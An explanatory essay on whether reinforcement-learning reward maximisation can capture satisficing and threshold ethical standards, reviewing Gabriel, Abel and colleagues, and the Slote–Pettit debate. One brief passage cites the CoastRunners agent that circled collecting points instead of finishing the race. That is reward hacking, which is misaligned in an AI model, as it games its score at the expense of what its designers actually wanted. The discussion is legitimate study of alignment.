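# Whether reward maximisation can represent satisficing and threshold-based ethical standards

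## The question and what it means to represent a standard

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Many ethical standards require only that a certain level be reached, such as each person having enough to live on or an act doing enough good. Under others, a promise or a right is binding until respecting it would cause too much harm. Whether reward maximisation can represent such standards is a question for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

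In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel raises the question while discussing what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment for any values and load the chosen values afterwards. Gabriel doubts this because reinforcement learning produces very powerful optimisers, which he expects to be easier to align with moral theories that have the same maximising structure. His main example is act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. He finds it "less obvious" how reinforcement learning could work for other theories, and the first he lists is satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods. He suggests that we might want an AI system to treat people with sufficient respect, but not with so much deference that other values suffer.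 He offers no proof that reinforcement learning cannot accommodate such theories, and concludes only that the methods engineers use may influence which values they can encode.

Roff (2020), whom Gabriel quotes on the parallel, argues more boldly in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a reinforcement learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian because its mathematics commits it to seeking more and more reward. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) report in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that engineers have tended to favour variants of utilitarianism because of this apparent fit. But the likeness covers only the instruction to maximise. As Roff grants, the designer decides what the reward measures. A designer could award a point for every kept promise and nothing for happiness, which would produce a maximiser with no utilitarian content.

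This makes Gabriel's classification of satisficing a little awkward. He places it among the non-consequentialist views and cites a 1984 exchange between the philosophers Michael Slote and Philip Pettit. But Slote presents satisficing as a form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's results determine whether it is right. For Slote, an act is right if its results are good enough. Such a theory can use the same scale of better and worse results as utilitarianism, but it sets a lower threshold for right action. Rights work differently, because they limit what anyone may do to a person for the sake of a larger total. Slote's view already gives the designer a natural candidate for the reward, the goodness of results, and any trouble comes from the instruction to maximise it.

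### Reward, return and policy

Suppose a robot delivers meals for a shelter on three evenings, starting with a full battery. If it goes out with a full battery, it delivers 10 meals and returns with a low battery. If it goes out with a low battery, it delivers 4 meals and the battery stays low. If it stays in to recharge, it delivers nothing and starts the next evening with a full battery. The designer gives it one point of *reward* per meal. A *policy* is a rule for what the robot does in each state (here, full or low battery). "Always go out" earns 10, 4 and 4, while "go out when full, recharge when low" earns 10, 0 and 10. The *return* is the total reward over the whole course of action, so the policies score 18 and 20, and a robot that maximises return will learn to recharge when its battery is low.

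Designers usually *discount* later rewards. They multiply each one by a number γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, always going out has a return of 16.84 and recharging has a return of 18.1. With γ at 0.5, the returns are 13 and 12.5, so the robot does better if it never recharges, although each policy still delivers the same number of meals as before. (Where chance affects the results, the robot maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability.) Suppose the shelter needs 18 meals over the three evenings. Both policies deliver enough, but one has a higher return than the other at either value of γ, and also with no discounting.

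The reward in this example is a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the present step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows it to depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier steps. A bonus on the third evening for having delivered 18 meals in total would break this rule, unless the designer included the evening and the running count in the state.

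The method rests on the *reward hypothesis*, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that anything people mean by a goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that the strength of this claim depends on what counts as a goal or purpose. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one of its dogmas and urges researchers to stay open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. People certainly can have "bring enough" as a purpose, so the hypothesis ought to cover it.

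### Three things called satisficing

Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He used it for a procedure in which a person sets a level, goes through the options, and takes the first that meets it. People choose this way because they lack information or because looking further takes too much time or effort. The procedure doesn't imply any ethical view. Someone who thinks she ought to do as much good as she can may still stop searching early, since she could use the time to do good elsewhere.

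As a *standard of rightness*, satisficing counts an act with good enough results as right, regardless of how hard it would be to find a better one. The act is right even if the agent has the full list of options in front of her and knows that one of the others is better. Slote and Pettit disagreed over that claim.

"Satisficing" can also name a *trait*, a settled tendency to be content with enough. Gabriel and Ghazavi's description of compassion in a machine also fits this sense of satisficing. They describe a standing disposition, which is a matter of what the agent would do across many different circumstances, not of its decisions within one task. Seeing a system stop at enough once doesn't establish the trait, because the system may have had nothing better available.

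A system that surveys every option and takes the best will meet a satisficing standard whenever any available act does, even though it has neither the satisficing procedure nor the trait. A system that runs Simon's procedure with its level at 50 will sometimes violate a standard whose level is 70. Roff doubts that utilitarians can keep their criterion of rightness separate from their decision procedure, and argues that trying to do so leads to inconsistency. Even if Roff is right about utilitarianism, the worry does not apply to satisficing, because a designer can set the level in the procedure and the level in the standard independently.

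### Senses of representation

Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice first decides what she wants done, then looks for a reward that will lead Bob to do it. Setting an ethical standard is part of Alice's job. For a standard that sorts options into permitted and forbidden, P is the set of permitted options and M is the set of options that maximise the reward.

The weakest requirement Alice might set is *selection*, where every option that maximises the reward is permitted (M ⊆ P). She might instead want an *exact match* (M = P), where every permitted option ties for the highest reward and no forbidden option reaches it. Abel and colleagues adopt this as their main account of how a reward captures a set of acceptable policies. An *order match* is the most demanding, because the reward must rank every pair of options as the standard does, ties included. It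 must, for example, rank a lie against a murder correctly, which an exact match leaves open. Bowling and colleagues read the reward hypothesis in this strong sense, so that one policy is at least as good as another under the goal exactly when it is at least as good under the reward. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can capture certain sets of policies or certain orderings of them, but the three senses differ even for a single choice.

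Suppose four acts would do 40, 70, 85 and 100 units of good, a standard permits any act that would do at least 70, and the reward equals the good done.

| Good done | Permitted by the standard? | Maximises the reward? | Shortfall from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | No | 60 |
| 70 | Yes | No | 30 |
| 85 | Yes | No | 15 |
| 100 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

A system that maximises this reward chooses the act worth 100. The standard permits that act, so selection holds. It would hold for any list on which at least one act reaches 70, because the best act on such a list must also reach 70. Exact match fails because the standard permits three acts and only one of them maximises the reward. The acts worth 70 and 85 fall short of the maximum reward by 30 and 15, though both fully meet the standard.

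How much this failure matters depends on what Alice needs the reward for. If she cares only that the system's own acts be permissible, a reward that selects permissible acts is enough. If she also uses the reward to assess other people's conduct, someone who did 70 will get a lower score than someone who did 100, even if they owed no more than 70. The act worth 100 may also have drawbacks that aren't included in its score, like the excessive deference in Gabriel's example. The standard allows the system to choose 70 or 85 to avoid these drawbacks, but the training pushes it to choose 100.

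Even selection depends on the reward measuring the right thing. Gabriel describes how an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. If the measure is faulty, the act with the highest reward may be the one worth 40.

Abel and colleagues also define a looser match, which the four acts satisfy. Acceptable policies may differ in value, provided that each lies within some margin ε of the best and every unacceptable policy does worse than all of them. With ε at 30, the acts worth 70, 85 and 100 fall inside the margin and the act worth 40 falls outside, so the plain measure of good separates the permitted acts from the forbidden one. But the margin is not part of the reward, and a system that simply maximises reward does not use it. Someone has to supply the cut-off separately and change how the system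 chooses. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) suggests roughly this, with a threshold τ for doing "well enough" that lets the agent act on a policy it estimates to be suboptimal. Under this proposal, designers must also be able to leave the threshold out, which seems sensible, since not every obligation has a point at which one has done enough. Quantilizers, which Gabriel mentions as a way to make an agent indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes, also change how the agent chooses and not just its reward.

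An order match requires Alice to know how her standard ranks the acts. If it only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, the three upper acts rank equally and the reward must give them the same value. But many people who accept a threshold also think it is better to do 100 than 70. Philosophers call doing more good than morality requires *supererogation*. A reward that ranks 100 above 70 cannot also tie the three acts at the top, so a maximiser that receives it will treat the extra good as if it were required.

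The standard may also contain no comparison between two permitted acts, for example because they serve different goods. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference between them, and their axioms allow only equal satisfaction. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* likewise says that a goal that a designer encodes in a reward cannot include incomparable options. A tie at the top therefore commits Alice to the view that the tied acts are equally good, which her standard may not imply.

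Unlike these matches, a further sense of representing the standard concerns why the system acts as it does. There is no formula for this sense. It requires the system to treat the fact that an act does enough as its reason for going no further. The requirement rests on a distinction that Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) draw in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. In their terms, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", while someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not. They add that "it maximized the reward" is an uninformative justification for anything a system does.

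Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that reward comes in degrees while right and wrong do not. The most natural way they see to represent rightness in a reinforcement learner is to count an action as right insofar as it belongs to the learner's optimal policy. If the reward for each of the four acts is the good it does, the acts worth 70 and 85 are wrong by this definition. A defender of the threshold must reject that conclusion, either by finding a reward that makes all three acts that meet the threshold optimal or by denying that the right act is always optimal.

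An exact match would correct the verdicts but might not change the reasons behind them. A system that picks the act worth 70 because it ties for the highest reward is still acting on the reward. An observer also cannot identify the reason from a single choice. If two systems can choose only between the acts worth 40 and 85, both may choose 85, one because it is enough and the other because it is the highest available. The difference can appear only if the options change. When the act worth 100 is added, the maximiser switches to it, while the satisficer may still choose 85.

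## Slote and Pettit on whether good enough can be right

A person *sub-maximises* when she knowingly chooses a worse option over an available better one, such as an act worth 85 when she could do one worth 100 with no extra effort or sacrifice. In the 1984 symposium "Satisficing Consequentialism", Michael Slote argued that such choices can be rational and morally right. Philip Pettit argued that they are irrational unless the agent has some further reason for making them. They disagreed about less than the word "satisficing" suggests, because both accepted that people often do well to stop looking once they have found something good enough.

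### Simon's procedure

Pettit divides Simon's procedure into three steps. The agent first sets an *aspiration level*, which is the lowest result she will accept. She then examines her options one at a time, and finally takes the first one that reaches that level.

In *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, Dreier (2004) gives the example of Hannah, who is selling her house and can't wait indefinitely for bids. She decides in advance to accept the first bid above $200,000, so she will take $205,000 if someone offers it on the first day. Dreier thinks a defender of maximising can easily explain cases like hers.

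Suppose Hannah receives one offer a week, which is equally likely to be $180,000, $200,000 or $220,000. An offer lapses if she refuses it, and each week of waiting costs her $10,000. Let V be what she can expect to end up with, after costs, if she waits for the next offer. If she plans to refuse $180,000 and accept anything higher, then

V = −10,000 + ⅓(V + 200,000 + 220,000)

because one time in three she refuses the offer and is back where she started. This gives V = $195,000. She should therefore accept $200,000, which is more than she can expect from waiting, and refuse $180,000, which is less. A seller who wants every dollar she can get would set her aspiration level at $195,000 and take the first offer above it. Hannah may be following Simon's procedure because she is a maximiser.

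In Simon's model, the agent never turns down an option she rates above the one she chooses. Byron, in his *Introduction* to a 2004 collection on satisficing, explains that Simon let agents score each outcome as 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, so that they needn't rate every outcome on a fine scale or estimate its probability. Byron imagines a bettor at a racetrack who would be satisfied with winning more than $100, or with losing $10 after a real chance of a big win. Under Simon's rule, he should bet on a long shot with a 4 per cent chance of winning, because both possible outcomes are satisfactory. He has no scale on which one satisfactory outcome is better than another, so he can't knowingly choose the worse of two. When Simon allows such comparisons, he expects a firm to choose the best of the available alternatives it knows of. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985),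 the lectures in which he replied to Pettit, Slote quotes Simon on this point and says that he wants to go further.

### Slote's cases

Utilitarians usually hold both that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences and that only the best consequences are good enough. Slote points out that these are separate claims, and that a consequentialist can accept the first and reject the second. In the 1985 lectures, he describes the resulting view as one on which an act is right if and only if its consequences are good enough in comparison with those of the other acts open to the agent. (A threshold could also be an absolute level, which does not depend on the alternatives.)

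Slote supports this view partly by analogy with choices that affect only the agent's own good. In his first case, a man moving to another town asks a price for his house that he considers satisfactory, though he might get more. He does so because he is content with a good price, not because he is anxious about finding a buyer or too rich to care about the money. The case shows only a failure to seek the best, because nobody has made him a better offer.

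Slote then changes the case so that the seller turns down a better prospect. A buyer who has made a firm offer expects to wait a few days for an answer, because the estate agent has told him that the seller is probably away. The agent advises the seller to use those days to see whether a better offer comes in, but the seller accepts at once. On Hannah's figures, the seller has a firm offer of $200,000 and could wait a week at no cost, with a one in three chance of getting $220,000 instead. Waiting is worth about $206,667 on average, but he prefers to take $200,000 now.

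The afternoon snack is also a case of rejecting something better. An office worker has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. He would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator next to his desk, and he isn't on a diet or worried about spoiling his dinner, but he feels fine as he is and leaves it. Slote grants that a snack is trivial enough for us to doubt whether the man is giving up anything good, so he turns to a fairy-tale hero with a single wish. The hero asks for enough money for his family and himself to live comfortably. He knows he could be better off, but keeps to his wish even when the grantor asks if he would like more. Slote notes that fairy tales are full of moralising about human folly but generally contain no criticism of such a wish.

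The 1984 paper also has cases about the good of other people. A hotel manager takes in stranded travellers and gives them the first suitable cabin she finds, without checking whether a better one is free. Here she is merely not seeking the best. She also gives them a good meal, but not the best available. If she knows that she could give them a better one at no further cost, she is rejecting the better option for them. The clearest case of rejection is a dying warrior who can make a wish for his family and asks that they be comfortable, when he could have asked for much more.

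Slote picks moral cases in which the agent could do better without sacrificing anything. Many people already believe that we may do less than the best when the best would ruin us, but that permission might rest on the sacrifice rather than on having done enough. The warrior would sacrifice nothing by asking for more, and he would violate no one's rights. If his modest wish is permissible, it must be because what he asks for is good enough. The lack of any sacrifice makes the case a good test, but it also makes Slote's verdict harder to accept, since the family loses something and nobody gains.

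One advantage Slote claims for his view is that it makes room for supererogation. As Byron observes, it is hard to see how anyone could go beyond duty if duty already requires the best available act. If 70 is enough, a person who does 85 has done more than she had to. Slote also claims that his view leaves room for personal projects. Someone who has done enough good can spend the evening practising the cello without having to show that this is the best use of her time. But the cellist would have to make a sacrifice to do more good. A permission to do less than the best only when the best act required a sacrifice would protect her just as well, and would not extend to the warrior.

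### Pettit's two theses

Pettit's reply depends on a distinction between two forms of consequentialism. *Narrow-scope* consequentialism uses consequences to assess only the options an agent chooses between. *Wide-scope* consequentialism also uses them to assess how the agent chooses, including her habits and motives. A wide-scope consequentialist may find that people who calculate before every act do less good than people with a few sensible habits. She would then recommend the habits, even though they sometimes lead to an act that isn't the best.

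Pettit's *thesis A* is that satisficing can be justified in this way. Satisficing makes decisions easier to compute, and it can be part of a good habit of moderation. Pettit treats these benefits as by-products of simply being satisfied with enough, and thinks people lose them by pursuing them directly. If a shopper stops in every shop to work out whether the effort saved outweighs the chance of finding better shoes next door, she loses the ease that satisficing was supposed to bring. Similarly, if a diner refuses a second dessert only after calculating that restraint will give her more pleasure in the long run, she is not really content with one.

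Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan developed a similar idea in 1986. On Tucker's account of it in *How to Think About Satisficing*, someone who ultimately aims to get as much good as possible may learn that she will succeed only if she forms the habit of aiming at enough for its own sake. She can then sincerely aim at enough for its own sake, even though she formed the habit in order to maximise.

Byron reports that the philosopher David Schmidtz objects to the appeal to moderation because the opposite of moderation is immoderation, not maximising. A person who considers three dozen cookies a satisfactory serving and stops there has satisficed without being moderate. Satisficing therefore brings the benefits of moderation only to someone whose aspiration level is already moderate.

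Pettit's *thesis B* is that sub-maximising without such a reason is irrational. He argues that an agent has a reason to choose the lesser option, because it is good enough. But the better option is good enough too, so she has no reason to choose the lesser one *in preference to* the better. He adds that she does have a reason to prefer the better option, because she herself judges it better, so all her reasons for preferring one to the other favour the option she rejects.

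Pettit also objects that Slote's agent does all the work of maximising and forgoes the benefit. Simon's agent saves time by leaving some options unexamined, but Slote's agent has to know about the better option to reject it, so she has already done the searching and comparing. This is a fair complaint about the revised house sale if the seller has had to estimate what waiting would bring. It has less force against the office worker, who can see the refrigerator from his desk. He learned about the snack with almost no effort, so Pettit can only object that the worker is wasting a pleasure.

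Pettit explains the appeal of Slote's examples by suggesting that the people in them have reasons that Slote leaves out. The hero may fear offending whoever grants the wish, or becoming corrupted or bored by wealth, in which case he is still seeking what is best for himself, broadly understood. Slote accepts that this may be true of some people who make modest wishes, but sees no reason to assume that it is true of all. He compares the assumption with psychological egoism, the theory that people always seek their own good. Egoists used to argue that even a person who dies for others is serving herself, because she prefers dying to the alternatives. Philosophers no longer find that argument convincing, because what a person prefers can differ from what benefits her. Slote thinks the moderate person is another example of this difference, since she can recognise that more money would be good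 for her and still not want it.

The comparison with altruism supports Slote's claim that sub-maximising is possible. It does not affect thesis B, because Pettit can agree that people sub-maximise and still hold that they are irrational when they do it for no further reason.

### Whether thesis B is true

Tucker breaks the main objection to satisficing into two premises, which correspond closely to Pettit's argument:

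- *Sufficiency*: if one option is better than a good-enough alternative, the agent has some reason to choose the better one.
- *Necessity*: if she has a reason to choose the better one, she may choose the alternative only if she has a countervailing consideration, meaning a reason of some other kind that counts against the better option.

Sufficiency is hard to deny. Tucker accepts it and notes that Slote, in a later book, also held that we have a standing reason to choose the best. Slote's moderate person isn't an ascetic. She would choose great wealth over poverty, and it would be odd if the extra good gave her no reason to do so.

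Most of the dispute is about Necessity. Slote replies to Pettit with the example of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one. A sensible person just picks a bale, so a choice can be rational even if the agent has no reason to prefer the chosen option to the other. That is a good answer to the first part of Pettit's argument but not to the second, because the hero has a reason to ask for more, while a person choosing between identical bales has no reason to prefer the one they leave.

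Slote therefore argues that the moderate person also has a reason for taking less: great wealth is much more than she needs. To show that a lack of need can be a reason, he imagines a free choice between one copy of the morning paper and two. Many people would take one, even if a second copy would be no trouble and nobody else wanted it. Slote thinks it would be arbitrary to let this reason break ties but never outweigh a gain in well-being. He compares that restriction with Henry Sidgwick's utilitarianism, in which equality matters only when two acts produce the same total happiness. He says that equality should matter more than that if it matters at all.

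His inference doesn't always hold, since some considerations can reasonably do nothing except break ties. A committee might list equally qualified candidates alphabetically without thinking that a name beginning with A makes up for weaker work. But if Slote is right that a lack of need can outweigh a benefit, the moderate person has a reason to decline the greater benefit. Tucker calls her choice *motivated submaximization* and groups it with choosing a lesser good to avoid violating someone's rights or to help one's own family. Pettit's thesis B is only about people who have no such reason, so if a lack of need is one, Slote has shown that his moderate person is rational but not that thesis B is false.

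Slote's treatment of the house sale suggests that being "good enough" doesn't by itself make a price acceptable. Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover had asked whether his moderate seller should turn down a firm $90,000 when $80,000 is also on offer. Slote answers that the seller certainly needn't. In his view, holding out for more money may be a kind of "grubbing", but accepting a higher price that is already on offer is not, and the seller might turn out to need the extra $10,000. These are sensible points, but they make the case depend on the unpleasantness of striving and on uncertainty about future needs. If $80,000 were acceptable simply because it was enough, it would still be acceptable when $90,000 was also on offer.

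Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, turns this point into a dilemma. A *general* satisficing rule would allow a person to choose any option above the threshold just because it is above the threshold. Tenenbaum finds this very implausible, since it would allow someone to choose worse ice cream over better ice cream that costs the same and is equally fattening. A *restricted* rule would allow such choices only in certain situations, for example when comparing the options would take too long. That is much more plausible, but then a maximiser can say that the person is accepting less of one thing, such as good ice cream, to get more of what she wants in her life as a whole.

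Tenenbaum thinks maximisers can also answer the objection that a seller who stops at $150,000 was permitted but not required to stop, and could just as rationally have held out a little longer. If the best available rule of thumb is rough, it will approve several stopping points. The seller may also not put an exact dollar value on her peace of mind, so that no single stopping point is best.

Tenenbaum looks for a stronger case for satisficing in goals that are vague and take a long time to achieve. His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon but hasn't decided exactly when, and a range of dates would count as success. He argues that maximising is impossible for many such goals, so the agent can only follow a satisficing rule. The fairy-tale wish may be a similar case, because if the hero can ask for any sum, there is always a larger one. Tucker calls cases with no best option Ever Better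 Situations, and says many philosophers think it is rational to choose some arbitrarily high amount in them. The hero has to sub-maximise, so the example gives little support to rejecting a best option when there is one.

Tucker rejects Necessity directly by distinguishing two kinds of strength a reason can have. A reason has *requiring* strength if it would be inappropriate to ignore it without a countervailing consideration. It has *justifying* strength if it makes an option appropriate unless something else rules the option out. Tucker suggests that the same good can have both kinds of strength up to a threshold and only justifying strength above it. Suppose one life contains 9,000,000 units of well-being and another 9,000,001. The extra unit would justify choosing the second life but doesn't require it, because the first life is already good enough. The shared 9,000,000 units justify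 choosing either.

If this is right, Pettit is correct that the satisficer has no reason to prefer the lesser option, but she doesn't need one, because the reason for choosing the better option doesn't require her to choose it. Tucker argues that critics of satisficing have mostly taken Necessity for granted. The best defence he finds in the satisficing literature is Shelly Kagan's remark that it is hard to imagine a reason that justifies without requiring.

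Tucker's proposal shows that a satisficer can be consistent, but not that people are no longer required to seek more well-being above some threshold, which Pettit doubts. Tucker himself calls the result a kind of stalemate. On intuition alone, the ice cream case favours Pettit, because few people would call it rational to choose the worse kind when nothing else is at stake. Tucker could answer that a few spoonfuls of ice cream do not settle whether a whole life is good enough. But a life already above the threshold would contain many such choices, and his proposal would allow the worse option in all of them.

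Slote also considers an objection based on Donald Davidson's account of weakness of will. According to Davidson, people act weakly when they intentionally do one thing while believing it would be better to do another. Slote replies that the moderate person believes only that the other choice would have a better *result* for her. She may still believe her own choice is the better *act*. Similarly, people who keep a promise to their own disadvantage can believe they have done the best thing without believing that it had the best results.

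That reply is more useful to Slote in his account of self-interest than in his ethics. The promise-keeper thinks that a promise matters apart from its results. A satisficing consequentialist cannot appeal to this, because he thinks that only results determine whether an act is right. Van Roojen (2004), in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, defends satisficing by giving up that restriction. He argues that it is rational to satisfice without thereby maximising if some of our reasons for acting have nothing to do with maximising value of any sort. Tucker doubts that this is a defence of "good enough". If a ban on lying justifies losing up to 10 units of good and a ban on torture up to 100, the loss that can be justified depends on how strong the ban is. The remaining good is "enough" only in the sense that the ban was strong enough to justify the loss.

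### Dreier's defence of ethical satisficing

Dreier agrees with Pettit that satisficing makes no sense as a theory of rational choice, but defends it as a theory of ethics. He thinks both theories face the same danger. A satisficer says that the option she rejects is better, so she must be able to explain what "better" means without referring to what she ought to aim at. Otherwise, calling the option better already means that she should choose it.

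Dreier's argument about rational choice comes from the foundations of decision theory, in which a utility is a numerical index of an agent's preferences. Byron illustrates the difficulty for satisficing with a person who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel. Her preference at the moment of choice presumably reflects every reason she has, including any fondness for moderation. If she then chooses the Shiraz because it is satisfactory, it is hard to see in what sense she preferred the Zinfandel. Slote could say that the Zinfandel would be better for her well-being, whatever she prefers. But then she may simply prefer the Shiraz, and choosing it would maximise her utility in the decision theorist's sense. Slote would be right that she isn't maximising her own good, and the decision theorist would have no objection.

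Dreier borrows an argument from Philippa Foot to raise the same difficulty for ethics, but concludes that ethical satisficing survives it. He explains the difference by appealing to supererogation, which is doing more than morality requires. We say that a person who gives a kidney to a stranger has done something better than she had to do. In ordinary moral talk, "better" doesn't mean "required", so an ethical satisficer can call the options she rejects better. It is less natural to say that someone has been more rational than rationality requires, although Slote thinks this is possible too.

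The kidney donor is a much easier case than the dying warrior. She takes a serious risk and gives up part of her body, so anyone who refuses to donate has an obvious countervailing consideration. Tucker therefore argues that supererogation supports either satisficing or motivated submaximization but does not show which, and he lists Dreier among the philosophers who usually end up defending the motivated kind. Supererogation shows that morality can permit less than the best, but for the warrior, Slote also needs morality to permit this when the best requires no sacrifice.

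### What follows for a designer

On Pettit's view, a designer can measure a system's success by how much good it does and still build it to satisfice. Suppose a delivery system could compare thousands of routes before each trip, but the meals would go cold in the meantime. A system that took the first route fast enough to keep the meals hot would do more good, so satisficing would be the right policy even by a maximising standard. Unlike the shopper who keeps checking whether it is worth looking further, the designer can do that calculation once, before the system runs.

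The threshold in such a system is only a means to better results, so the designer should change it when the costs change. Hannah's level was $195,000 when waiting cost $10,000 a week. If waiting cost $5,000 a week, the same reasoning would give a level of $205,000, so she should refuse $200,000 and hold out for $220,000. A designer who follows Pettit should likewise raise the system's aspiration level as computation gets cheaper. Once the system knows about acts worth 85 and 100, choosing 85 without some other reason is a fault.

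For Slote, the threshold marks how much good morality requires, and faster computers have no bearing on that. The designer would have to build it into the measure of success, so that an act worth 85 did not count as a mistake just because an act worth 100 was available. She wouldn't have to stop the system from choosing 100. As Tenenbaum notes, most plausible satisficing rules permit people to stop at enough and do not oblige them to. (He mentions Pettit's version as an exception, because it tells the agent to take roughly the first option above the threshold.)

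Dreier's distinction applies to what the designer means by the reward. Bowling and colleagues treat the reward as a full ranking of policies by how well they serve the goal. If the designer does too, she wants a policy with a lower return less, all things considered, and it makes no sense for her to add that the lower return is good enough. Any threshold she believes in should already have affected the ranking. But if the reward measures a single good, such as the number of meals delivered, she can consistently say that more meals would be better and that 18 are enough.

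## What counts as enough, and the objection that satisficing permits needless harm

Under Slote's formula, an act is right if its results are good enough, but this gives no guidance until someone specifies how good that is. Turri's encyclopedia entry *Satisficing* lists this as one of the main challenges for satisficers. Philosophers have given at least four kinds of answer. An act can be right on one answer and wrong on another, so a designer has to choose between them before writing a reward.

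### Four versions of "enough"

An *absolute* standard sets a fixed level, such as 70 units of good, and permits any act whose outcome reaches it. If no available act would reach that level, the agent must do the best she can.

A *comparative* standard permits any act that comes reasonably close to the best one available. Slater (2023) notes in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that Slote suggested a percentage or some other mathematical function of the good the agent could produce. That percentage could apply to the best outcome's total value or to the possible improvement. If things stand at 40 and the agent could raise them to 80, a three-quarters standard requires her to reach 60 on the first reading and 70 on the second. The choice matters because the zero on a scale of good is often arbitrary. If we add 100 to every value, the agent starts at 140 and could reach 180. Three quarters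 of 180 is 135, so she now passes by doing nothing, whereas three quarters of the improvement still requires the same act as before.

A third standard permits any *net improvement*. Slote finds it in Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, who in places calls an act right if it adds more to happiness than it takes away. Slote doesn't endorse this version. Dale Jamieson and Robert Elliot later proposed judging people by a similar test, whether they are making the world better. They call this progressive consequentialism and offer it as an alternative to satisficing.

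The last kind of standard limits the *burden* on the agent. She must do as much good as she can without giving up more, or trying harder, than morality can reasonably require. This standard sets no fixed level of good, because what counts as enough depends on how much sacrifice or effort it would take her to do more.

The table shows the minimum that each of the first three standards accepts. The absolute level is set at 70, and the comparative standard is set at three quarters of the possible improvement.

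| Outcome if the agent does nothing | Best outcome she can reach | Absolute | Comparative | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 50 | More than 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 70 | 70 | More than 40 |
| 80 | 100 | 70 | 95 | More than 80 |

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka describes how the absolute and comparative standards differ. They can agree when things are below the satisfactory level and the agent can raise them a little above it. When that level is out of reach, the absolute standard is as strict as maximising. When things are already above it, the absolute standard doesn't require the agent to improve them at all, but the comparative standard still does.

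### Hurka's case for an absolute level

Hurka finds the absolute standard very attractive when the good is a state of mind such as pleasure or contentment. He takes Slote's example of an office worker who feels fine and leaves a free snack uneaten, and adds a bystander who could fetch it for him. She would have to cheer him up if he were miserable, but she needn't bring him the snack when he is already content. Hurka calls happiness a *normatively satiable* value, meaning that a happy person can always become happier, but no one is morally required to make them so.

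Hurka thinks the same standard fails for achievement. Someone with the talent of Bach or Einstein could pass any threshold within most people's reach with little effort, and would then have no duty to develop his talent further. Raising the threshold would not help, because most people would never reach it. One could reply that Bach owes us more work only because other people enjoy the music. Hurka answers that people also have a duty to develop their talents for their own sake, and that this duty is, if anything, stronger for more talented people.

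Hurka rejects the comparative standard for pleasure because it permits needless suffering. He describes a person in intense pain, all of which you could relieve without sacrificing anything. If three quarters of the possible improvement is enough, you do nothing wrong by leaving him with a quarter of his pain, or by treating three patients out of four and ignoring the fourth.

An absolute standard allows something similar higher up the scale. If contentment begins at 70, a bystander with an aspirin is allowed to leave a person at 75 with a mild headache. Hurka could accept this, since the person is doing reasonably well. He objects to leaving people badly off, and an absolute standard rules that out whenever the agent can bring them up to the required level. He claims only that intuitions on balance favour different rules for different goods. That still gives a designer a reason not to use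 one rule for everything the reward measures.

The two standards also require different information. To check an act against an absolute level, a designer needs to estimate only that act's outcome, unless it falls short and she has to find out whether any other act would do better. To apply a comparative standard, she must first estimate the best attainable outcome. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the best act is worth 90, a three-quarters standard requires 67.5, so an act worth 70 passes. If the best act is worth 100, the standard requires 75 and the same act fails. A system that overlooks the act worth 100 will therefore wrongly count 70 as enough. A more capable system, with better acts available, will have to do more good to meet the same standard. Looking for the best act also uses up the time that Simon's procedure was supposed to save.

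### Preventing good for no reason

In the last row of the table, the absolute standard accepts 70 although the outcome would be 80 if the agent did nothing. The philosopher Ben Bradley built an objection on this gap in 2006, and Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, restates it in a general form. Here it is for a caretaker whose building is about to receive a gift:

1. An act is right if its outcome is worth at least 70.
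2. If the caretaker does nothing, the gift will arrive and the outcome will be worth 100.
3. She can step in and reduce the gift, so that the outcome is worth 70. Nobody gains from this.
4. So it is right for her to step in.
5. But it is wrong to prevent 30 units of good for no reason.
6. So the first premise is false.

The argument is valid, and few people would want to deny the fifth premise, but Slote's own examples make that premise awkward for him to accept. Like the residents, the dying warrior's family ends up with 70 when they could have had 100 without making anyone worse off, yet Slote permits the warrior's modest wish. Many people will judge the caretaker more harshly because she stops a benefit from arriving, while the warrior only fails to provide one. But a satisficing consequentialist can't appeal to that difference if he holds that only outcomes matter. Hurka's examples don't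 help him either, since they concern people who decline to improve a good situation, not people who make it worse.

Chappell adds that the permission has nothing to do with why many philosophers turn to satisficing, which is that maximising seems to ask too much. Someone who gives a hundred dollars to charity, in Turri's example, may have done enough without giving away nearly everything she owns. But it isn't too much to ask the caretaker to leave the gift alone. The absolute standard also gives a strange account of supererogation, because if 70 is enough, the caretaker goes beyond the call of duty just by letting the gift arrive.

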